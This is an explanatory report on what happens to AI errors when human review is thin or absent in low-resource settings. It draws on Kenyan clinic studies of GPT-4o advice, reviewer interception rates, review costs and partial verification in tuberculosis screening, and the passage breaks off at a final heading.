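# AI without human review in low-resource settings: what happens to errors, and what lighter oversight can do

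## What is a human backstop, and why does it disappear where money and staff are short?

A human backstop is a person who can stop or correct an AI system's output before it takes effect. A radiologist who looks at a chest X-ray after software has scored it, and who can overrule the score, is a backstop. So is a moderator who reads a post before the platform removes it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to deal with the risks that remain after technical safeguards. But reviewers must be paid and need time to review, and in many poorer regions AI systems now answer health questions, sort patients for testing and take down posts without a human backstop.

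Oversight is a wider term than human backstop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, by monitoring the system and intervening when something is wrong. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the job, so a doctor who happens to work nearby does not count. The overseer also needs the understanding to recognise a bad output and the power to change it.

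Human backstops vary in how closely they follow individual outputs. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use "human-in-the-loop" for someone who confirms or corrects outputs as the system produces them, such as a researcher who checks the patients that software has picked for a clinical trial. With a "human-on-the-loop", the system runs on its own while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong or the system hands over a case it cannot process. Other backstops see only aggregate results, such as the share of X-rays flagged this month or a slow drift in accuracy. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight.

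A person who must approve each output is a backstop for all of them, while someone who monitors the system is a backstop only for the outputs they notice. Someone who reads only totals can have the system retrained next month but cannot help the patient it sent home this morning. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend choosing between the first two roles by risk, with a person in the loop to approve outputs where errors could do serious harm, and a person on the loop to monitor them where they could not. That advice suits an organisation with enough staff for either role, but in a clinic with one clinician on duty, staffing tends to determine the choice before risk is considered.

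### From passive tool to autonomous agent

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, place the diagnostic AI used in sub-Saharan Africa on a range that starts with the passive tool, a reference database that returns information when a clinician queries it. Next is decision support, where the software makes a recommendation or flags an anomaly unprompted, and the clinician still interprets it and is responsible for the result. A semi-autonomous system produces outputs that staff may act on without required review, usually because of workload or poor infrastructure. At the far end, staff treat the output as final and there is no review step.

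They call a diagnostic system autonomous when it meets three conditions:

- it analyses a particular patient's data, such as symptoms, images or test results, without needing a clinician's input at the time;
- it produces a diagnosis, triage category or recommendation that somebody is meant to act on;
- no mandatory human review stands between that output and the clinical action.

The third condition depends more on the clinic than on the software. An X-ray program that is decision support in a hospital where a radiologist must sign every report becomes an autonomous agent in a village where nobody signs them. If review is customary but not required, the program can even switch from one to the other within the same clinic, because staff may check its results on a quiet morning and skip the check on a crowded one.

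### What "low-resource" covers

The term "low-resource" describes a setting, and settings differ widely within one country. The most visible shortage is of clinicians. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In Kenya and many other countries, clinical officers fill the gap. They are non-physician clinicians with a three-year diploma who diagnose and prescribe independently, often with no senior colleague to ask. In those clinics, the officer using an AI is the only person available to check its advice.

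Records are often incomplete too. Mandaliya, Orangi and colleagues (2026), in *Economic burden of typhoid among hospitalised children in Kenya*, used data from a network of Kenyan public hospitals. They had to fill in missing values, and the dataset had no variable that directly described how severe a case was. Because that network exists to collect such data, a reviewer who wants to know whether an AI's advice turned out well will usually have even less information.

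Regulation is sparse. Brown and Yamoah report that, as of 2024, seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had put formal AI regulation into effect. Even where a medical device regulator exists, it may not oversee a given AI tool. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that the tool in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues fell outside its remit.

A setting's language can also be low-resource, meaning it has too little digital text or labelled data to train and test AI well. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) put health workers' questions, gathered in Rwanda from December 2024, to five large language models (AI systems that generate text). One of them, Meditron-70B, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. The other four, including GPT-4o and Gemini-2, scored an average of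 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English on a five-point scale. This drop was small, and their answers still scored above those of local clinicians. Kinyarwanda is only one language, though, and the result is weak evidence of how models perform in languages with less digital text.

The shortage of people who know how to check AI is separate from the shortage of medical expertise. In interviews for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026), 21 AI researchers and innovators from 13 countries called human oversight indispensable, partly because health models often rely on data from rich countries. They also described developers and regulators who lack training in AI ethics and governance and depend on foreign experts.

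### Four ways the backstop goes missing

Sometimes designers leave out the human backstop. Tuberculosis programmes in Tanzania use CAD4TB, software that scores chest X-rays for signs of the disease. Brown and Yamoah describe it as able to run at remote sites with no internet connection and no trained reader. This is its selling point, because these sites lack radiologists.

Elsewhere, review is required but lapses when staff are busy. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes. In a clinic working at that pace with a full waiting room, staff can easily skip a required double-check of the software's triage category. Brown and Yamoah name workflow pressure as a usual cause of semi-autonomous use, but their paper is a synthesis of published work and does not report how often this happens.

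A third way human review disappears is that a company cuts it to save money. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside contractors to enforce its content rules as it brought in more advanced AI, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). In June, the Financial Times reported that the switch was part of a cost-cutting plan that could save billions of dollars a year, and that AI had already taken over about half of human review requests, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta is a wealthy company, but it has long sent moderation work to contractors in places such as Kenya, and a budget decision in California can remove reviewers there. Cuts also increase the workload of the remaining staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison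 Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report from November in which employees said that "skeleton teams" remained, some with half their former staff. Meta disputes that account.

The last way is the hardest to see from outside, because a person is still there. Review becomes nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, skill or authority to change the result, for example when a nurse must countersign every triage category but cannot open the patient's record or alter the category. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm creates an "illusion of human control". Kandikatla and Radeljić add that such a person can be blamed for the system's failures. Under Brown and Yamoah's definition, a system with a mandatory sign-off does not count as autonomous, even if the sign-off never stops anything.

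### What a few minutes of checking cost

Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics from April to July 2025. Using the model cost an average of US$0.04 per patient. How much of a person's time would the same money buy?

Public-sector pay gives a rough estimate of what human review costs. *Examining the absorption of post-internship medical officers into the public sector*, a 2023 Kenyan case study, gives recommended monthly salaries of about US$840 for a registered clinical officer and US$2,100 for a medical officer (a qualified doctor). Mandaliya and colleagues convert monthly salaries into a cost per minute by assuming a 40-hour week, which is about 10,400 minutes a month. On that basis, a clinical officer costs roughly 8 cents a minute and a doctor 20 cents. Spending three minutes checking one AI output would then cost about 24 cents with the clinical officer and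 61 cents with the doctor, six and fifteen times the output's price of four cents.

The estimate is rough but probably of the right order of magnitude. A 2022 costing from Eswatini, *Human resource needs and costs for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis provision*, gives 16 cents a minute for a nurse, twice the Kenyan figure for a clinical officer. Both sides of the comparison omit some costs. The salaries exclude allowances, and no clinician works every paid minute. The four cents cover only the text the model processed, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that the full cost of owning such a system would be higher.

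The cost gap is far wider where the AI would answer alone instead of assisting a clinician already present. Rutunda and colleagues paid an average of US$5.43 for a general practitioner's written answer to a health worker's question and US$3.80 for a nurse's. The models' answers cost US$0.0035 in English and US$0.0044 in Kinyarwanda. The researchers suspect that consultants' rates inflated the human figures. The Kenyan salaries support this, since US$3.80 would pay a Kenyan nurse for more than 45 minutes.

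They also worked out what it would take to check every answer. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, the model would generate 14.4 million answers over 240 working days, for about US$63,000. Checking them all would cost more than US$13 million, even at a tenth of the US$9.17 per assessment that the study paid its expert evaluators. Three-minute checks at a Kenyan clinical officer's pay would lower the cost to about US$3.5 million, but would require nearly 350 clinicians working full time, without leave or patients of their own.

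Some of the clinicians needed to check an AI's output may already be trained but out of work. According to the World Health Organization's 2026 release *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify*, the African region has only 46% of the health workers it needs, yet an estimated 943,000 trained health workers there were unemployed in 2024. Down To Earth's *Africa adopts plan to add 3 million health workers by 2035* gives an average unemployment rate of 27% in the profession. So in some places, there is nobody to check the AI partly because nobody is paying for the post. Hiring unemployed clinicians would not fully solve the problem, because a qualified nurse still needs training to recognise an AI's mistakes, and a ministry with money for 350 more clinicians might reasonably prefer them to see patients.

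### Letting the software choose what a person sees

A cheaper arrangement is to have staff review only the cases the software flags. Screening software typically gives each case a score and flags those above a set threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. A true case it fails to flag is called a missed case, or false negative.

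Suppose a program screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 have the disease:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and specificity is 760 out of 950, or 80%. Even so, only 45 of the 235 flagged people, about one in five, are ill. If the disease were rarer, with 10 cases per 1,000 people, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 9 correct flags and 198 false alarms, so only about one flagged person in 23 would be ill.

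Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the clinic in the table raises it so that the program flags 35 of the 50 ill people and 57 of the 950 healthy ones, specificity rises to 94% and sensitivity falls to 70%. At three minutes a case, a clinician would need 50 hours to review all 1,000 people, just under 12 hours for the 235 flagged at the lower threshold, and about four and a half hours for the 92 flagged at the higher one. The higher threshold saves the clinic about seven hours of work, but the program misses 15 ill people instead of 5.

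## How many of an AI's mistakes does a human reviewer catch?

A clinician's review of flagged cases protects patients only if the clinician notices when the program is wrong. The interception rate is the share of harmful AI outputs that the reviewer stops. If the rate is 100%, removing the reviewer exposes patients to every harmful output. If it is near zero, the reviewer costs money and gives false comfort, and patients lose little without one. The most direct evidence on the rate in a low-resource setting comes from one tool in one chain of Kenyan clinics, and experiments elsewhere help explain the result.

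### Automation bias

People tend to accept automated advice even when it is wrong and they have contrary evidence in front of them, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it, overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag and acting on incorrect advice. The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and those who already liked AI also corrected fewer.

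Expertise helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Sánchez treats such results as a signal that needs confirming, because they come from single, simulated reading sessions.

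Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment. Since only half of their cases came with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

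One experiment comes close to measuring the share of an AI's mistakes that a reviewer catches. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors from 21 countries answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and answered again. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that anyone can download. The doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 31 times (65%).

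Doctors resisted the AI's wrong answer far more often when they thought that none of the cited sources supported it (23 of 25 decisions) than when they thought that at least one did (8 of 23). These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. The 65% is also a generous estimate of interception, because it leaves out every case in which the doctor did not know the answer to begin with. Doctors in those cases have less basis for rejecting a wrong suggestion.

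Two other studies report reassuring results, but neither gives the rate at which reviewers caught the AI's mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, but the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it did make the resulting errors larger. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers could not tell from doctors' notes whether their patients had used the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would be the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

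### When the reviewer is weaker than the machine

A reviewer can also reject an AI's answer when it is right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems tested, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what a reviewer does. Because the experiments used different scoring, they averaged the differences in standard deviations. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

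When people were better than the AI, combining the two outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

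Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. They found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Recent medical studies have similar results. In *RareLens* (2026), doctors diagnosed rare diseases better with the system's help than before, but not as well as the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors benefited from AI advice as either a first or a second opinion, but showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

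An average score is not enough to decide whether to remove the weaker reviewer, because it gives equal weight to catching an AI error and changing a right answer to a wrong one. In a clinic, one may matter far more than the other, since one missed case of meningitis is worse than many unnecessary blood tests. Judging a reviewer's value requires counting the two separately, in real work.

### What clinical officers did with harmful advice

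Penda Health is a private social enterprise that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics are open day and night, and clinical officers see most of the patients. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. After writing up a visit, a clinical officer could press a button to send the notes, with the patient's identity removed, to GPT-4o. The model listed possible diagnoses and gaps in the examination, and suggested tests and treatment. The officer could use or ignore any of it.

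*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers July to September 2024, when officers used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. The researchers drew a random sample, balanced by age, and recruited thirty Kenyan doctors to read 1,469 records. For each visit, the doctors had the officer's first notes, the model's response and the final notes, so they could judge whether the advice was sound and whether the officer had taken it. Both judgements are needed to calculate an interception rate.

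Some of the mistakes reflect a lack of local knowledge. Kenyan officers write "FGC" for "fair general condition", but GPT-4o read it as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where lower readings are expected. In another response, it reported no signs of dehydration when the notes did not mention hydration at all. The officer who wrote "FGC" will spot that mistake at once, but the made-up hydration finding is harder to notice because it is plausible. The doctors found fabricated or inaccurate content like this in 50 responses (3.4%).

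Harmful advice was more common. The doctors identified it in 115 responses (7.8%), whereas Penda's earlier audit of 100 cases had found none. They rated 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Unsuitable medication was the most common fault, followed by failure to mention a diagnosis the officer needed to consider. The officer appeared to have adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases, partly in 42, and not at all in 48.

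That gives an interception rate of 48 out of 115, or 42% (95% confidence interval 33% to 51%). If every partial adoption counted as a catch, the rate would be 78%. An officer who orders a sensible test suggested in a response but leaves out the unsuitable drug has arguably caught the error, but one who prescribes the drug at a lower dose has not.

Follow-up found no harm to patients in these 67 cases, but they are too few to rule out a low rate of harm. If one in fifty such cases led to harm, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing none in 67.

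The doctors also had safety concerns about the officers' first notes in 547 visits (37%), and rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 137 of those. The AI's advice reduced or removed a risk in 118 visits. In another 362, the officer kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the AI. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice.

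Officers may have followed bad advice more readily than good because it took less effort to follow. In a check the researchers made afterwards, many of the cases rated as major turned out to be judgement calls, and most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the officer's notes. An officer can follow that kind of advice by leaving the notes alone, whereas helpful advice usually requires a change. People in the labelling experiment also corrected less when correction took work. If this explanation is right, the 58% is weaker evidence of the model's power to mislead than it appears to be. The interception rate is still low, because an officer's mistake stays in place when the model agrees with it.

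One evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 major cases, and another panel might have set a different threshold for rating a case as major.

### How much harm gets through

Two numbers determine how many harmful outputs reach a patient's care. Call the share of outputs that contain harmful advice *e*, and the interception rate *c*. A harmful output gets through when the AI produces it and the reviewer does not stop it, so the rate per case is

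*e* × (1 − *c*).

At Penda in 2024, *e* was 0.078 and the interception rate *c* was 0.42, which gives about 46 uncaught harmful outputs per 1,000 visits. Without a reviewer, all 78 would go uncaught. The table keeps *e* at 0.078 and varies *c*.

| Interception rate | Where the rate comes from | Harmful outputs that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No reviewer | 78 |
| 42% | Penda, with partial adoption counted as a miss | 46 |
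| 65% | Dermatology questions, Chanda and colleagues | 28 |
| 78% | Penda, with partial adoption counted as a catch | 17 |

Because the two terms multiply, a better model can substitute for a reviewer. A model with an *e* of 46 per 1,000 and no reviewer would let through as many harmful outputs as GPT-4o did with a clinical officer reading every output. An organisation that switches to a model with half the errors, but loses a reviewer who caught half of them, would let through as many errors as before.

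The formula so far treats the reviewer as a filter that can only remove harm. To include the good advice that reviewers reject, let *b* be the share of cases in which the AI's advice would avert a harm, and *o* the share of those in which the reviewer overrides it. The total with a reviewer is then

*e* × (1 − *c*) + *b* × *o*.

If the AI's advice took effect without review, the total would be *e*. So a reviewer reduces harm only when *e* × *c* is larger than *b* × *o*, that is, when the reviewer blocks more harmful outputs than useful ones. At Penda, the officers stopped 48 harmful outputs in 1,469 visits, or 33 per 1,000. In 362 visits, or 246 per 1,000, they passed over helpful guidance and continued with a risky plan. On a raw count, the officers' final say did more harm than good, by about seven and a half to one.

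That ratio is not a sound basis for deciding how to run a clinic. The balance would reverse if the average stopped error were eight times as serious as the average missed benefit, and the study does not compare their seriousness. A single response could also contain one harmful suggestion and one helpful one, so the two counts may overlap. Most importantly, AI Consult produced paragraphs of suggestions for a person to choose from. An AI whose advice took effect without review would have to settle on a single plan, and it would make its own errors in doing so. The ratio does show that stopping errors is only half of a reviewer's performance, and that the other half is acting on helpful advice.

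### The AI as a check on the clinician

One response to officers ignoring so much good advice is to make it harder to ignore. In January 2025, Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically. Each time an officer finished a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviewed it in the background. A green mark meant no concern, and a yellow bell offered advice. A red pop-up signalled a serious problem, and the officer had to acknowledge it before going on. This reverses the usual arrangement because the AI checks the human's work for errors, but the human still makes the final decision.

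Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, gave an example in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Njeri had thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert appeared about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. Njeri heard a murmur with a stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested the new version across 39,849 visits in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians, in effect at random. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 of the visits without knowing which had involved AI. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made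 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. This implies that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and about half of visits with it. The panel's standard was demanding, and its doctors often disagreed on how to apply it. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, and raters may judge the same care more favorably when the notes are fuller.

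The AI reviewer also missed errors, so an officer who took a green verdict to mean "all clear" would often have been mistaken. The panel found errors in 20.5% of diagnoses and 33.6% of treatments that the AI had last rated green, compared with 46.2% and 68.1% of those rated red.

At first the alerts changed little. In the opening weeks, 35% to 40% of visits at Penda ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. This was partly because the AI's responses arrived too slowly when many clinicians were online, and because some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone for medicine. In early tests, alerts had appeared only when the patient moved on to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

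Penda sped up the software, then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool. It also coached officers individually and showed each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The interception rate can therefore change, but Penda raised the response to warnings by using supervisors' time, which low-resource clinics tend to lack.

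Officers also spent more time with patients, a median of 16.4 minutes a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it. At the earlier estimate of 8 cents a minute for a clinical officer, the extra 3.4 minutes cost about 27 cents a visit, several times the price of the model's output.

Staff filed twelve patient safety reports over the ten weeks, two of which involved deaths. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after a visit in which the tool, running in the background, generated several red alerts that nobody could see. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died early in the rollout. The tool had recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing, but the display was unreliable then, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer saw the alerts. They found no report in which the tool's advice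 had created a new risk.

In March 2026 the Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu pointed out how differently the two Penda studies read, and took the contrast as a reason for caution (Okumu, 2026, *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*). Both studies can be right, because a tool can reduce the total number of errors while adding a few of its own. One study examined advice that officers had asked for, and counted the harmful responses. The other examined a redesigned tool that interrupted them, and counted the errors left in the clinicians' work.

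### Did patients do better?

A panel that reads notes cannot tell whether patients recovered faster. In the randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, research assistants telephoned patients three and fourteen days after their visit. The trial used the automatic version of the tool with GPT-4o's May 2025 release. It enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without. The outcome was treatment failure, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

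Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for each patient's officer and clinic, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The clinics were unevenly split between the two groups. Zimmerman contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. This imbalance makes the raw totals misleading if failure is more common at some clinics than at others.

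After adjustment, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from thirteen fewer to one more. The trial therefore could not confirm a benefit or rule out a small one. It was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for clinics where most patients get better anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Rare harms are even harder to detect. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths in the trial to the tool, but a serious error in one visit per 10,000 would probably not have shown up.

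The notes improved much more clearly than the patients' health did. With the tool, officers had 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Yet among patients with a fever of 38°C or more, Agweyu and colleagues found that officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without, and correct antibiotic use did not differ detectably. These groups were small (145 and 170 patients). Officers could also copy parts of the AI's text into the record, so some of the improvement in the notes may be text the AI wrote. This also matters for the first Penda study, which counted harmful advice as having got through if it was "reflected in the final notes". An officer may write down a suggestion without acting on it, or give a drug without updating the note.

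Six experienced family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's decision justified in only 284.

At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions were failures to use advice that the panel considered sound, because neutral and unsafe alerts could account for at most 82. This is the override term again, measured by a different panel on a later version of the tool, and it is again much larger than the number of harmful outputs that an officer could have intercepted. The 4.2% of red alerts that were unsafe is not comparable with the 7.8% of responses that were harmful in 2024, because red alerts are short warnings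 about the most serious problems and the earlier figure covered whole consultations.

### Newer models, and no clinician in the room

All three Penda studies used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Newer models should lower *e*. Chanda and colleagues tested their dermatology system with five models. It answered 85.5% of exam-style questions correctly with the weakest, Gemma 3, and 93.0% with GPT-5. But GPT-5 still got about one in five open-ended questions wrong when they were written from case reports that the models could not have seen in training.

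There is less reason to expect *c* to rise. A better model is likely to stop making some of the obvious errors, such as the misread "FGC", and the rest will look more like good advice. Reviewers may also relax. Njeri told NPR that the tool's recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, which gives a person who sees five or six patients an hour little reason to scrutinise them. This is an inference, and although it fits the doctors who deferred to well-cited wrong answers, they were answering test questions with no patient waiting.

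Newer models with nearly the same *e* can also need different amounts of review, depending on how well a review rule picks out the cases they got wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on clinical audits, in which the system searches a patient's record to answer a question such as whether a scan was followed by kidney injury. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right alone and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To raise the combined accuracy of AI and clinician to 76%, the clinician would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

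The figure of 78 per 1,000 is also a poor forecast for an AI that works alone, because the Penda clinical officers did more than catch errors. They also examined the patient, chose what to write down and supplied nearly all the information the model had. Removing the officer therefore changes *e* as well as *c*, and the Penda studies cannot show by how much. They do show that missing information can leave the AI unable to help. In three of the twelve safety reports, the AI could not have changed the outcome because the officer had not entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

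## Why do errors go unseen when nobody checks the output?

The error rates from Penda are known only because people read the AI's output alongside what the clinical officer wrote. A reviewer stops errors before they reach the patient and also leaves a record of them, since each correction marks a case the system got wrong, and enough corrections give an error rate. Without a reviewer, no one does either. Gaube and colleagues describe systemic oversight, in which someone watches totals for signs of trouble, but that person would then have no corrections to count.

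When nobody reviews an AI's output, no rejections are recorded, however many errors it makes, so an error can come to light only through a later test, a returning patient or a complaint. A reviewer's record omits the errors the reviewer misses, but it can still reveal an increase. At Penda in 2024, officers rejected fewer than half of the harmful outputs that the panel of doctors found, so a manager who counted only rejections would have badly underestimated the error rate. But if harmful outputs had doubled and officers had kept rejecting the same share, rejections would have doubled too, and the manager could have noticed.

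### Checking only the flagged cases

When screening software flags people, they get a confirmatory test, which exposes false alarms. Those it doesn't flag usually go home without one, because the software is meant to save tests. Researchers call this partial verification, and it leaves the number of missed cases unknown.

Most of the documented examples involve software that scores chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Health workers in one Zambian project screened 18,194 people and X-rayed 10,763, but only 2,212 had an X-ray, a sputum sample and complete test results, according to *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (2025). *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Philippine project that estimated the effect of raising its threshold for testing. The higher threshold would save 41.9% of laboratory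 tests instead of 24.9%, and miss 10.0% of cases instead of 4.4%. Chen and colleagues call these figures "pseudo-estimates" because most people below the threshold never had a test.

In this invented example, a programme screens 10,000 people a year, of whom 200 are ill. Its software has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. After the programme replaces its X-ray machine, sensitivity falls to 65% on the new images, while specificity stays the same. Everyone the software flags takes a confirmatory test that is always right.

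| | Old machine | New machine | Do staff know the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged and confirmed | 170 | 130 | Yes |
| Healthy people flagged | 1,960 | 1,960 | Yes |
| Ill people missed | 30 | 70 | No |
| Healthy people not flagged | 7,840 | 7,840 | No |

The programme now sends home more than twice as many ill people as before, but staff see confirmed cases fall by 24% and could reasonably conclude that the disease is becoming less common. They know only the number of confirmed cases, which equals the number of ill people multiplied by the sensitivity. A total of 130 could come from 200 ill people at 65% sensitivity or 153 at 85%.

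Testing a large enough random sample of the unflagged people would separate the two explanations, but 500 people would be too few to do so reliably. A sample of that size would include about 2 ill people with the old machine and 4 with the new one. By chance alone, it would include four or more with the old machine about one time in eight, and two or fewer with the new one nearly one time in five.

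A tuberculosis project in Manila had a similar pattern in its real figures after it deliberately raised the score at which its software referred people for testing. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff tested sputum only from people who scored above this threshold or had symptoms. The laboratory could handle about 30 software referrals a day, so the team set the threshold partly by the referral rate. When the threshold rose from 28 to 32, referrals fell from 32.6% to 24.7% of those screened. The share of tests that came back positive rose from 15.2% to 17.4%, which looks like better targeting, but confirmed cases fell from 4.9% to 4.2% of everyone screened. If tuberculosis was equally common in both periods, the higher threshold missed about 38 people whom the lower one would have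 found. The drop is also small enough to be chance, and the project's data cannot show whether it was.

Checking only a few of the people a test didn't flag can also give a misleading error rate. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the biopsied patients in each group are typical of that group, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, and the sensitivity is only 57%. This corrected estimate depends heavily on the five cancers found in patients with normal scans. It would be 69% if the biopsies had found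 three, and 49% if they had found seven.

The confirmatory test makes mistakes too. In a study of people living with tuberculosis patients, which Chen and colleagues also review, the routine test on a single sputum sample found only 7 of 23 cases. Programmes therefore record some of the software's correct flags as false alarms. A programme that trusts those records may raise the software's threshold to eliminate these apparent false alarms.

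### Missed patients who do not come back

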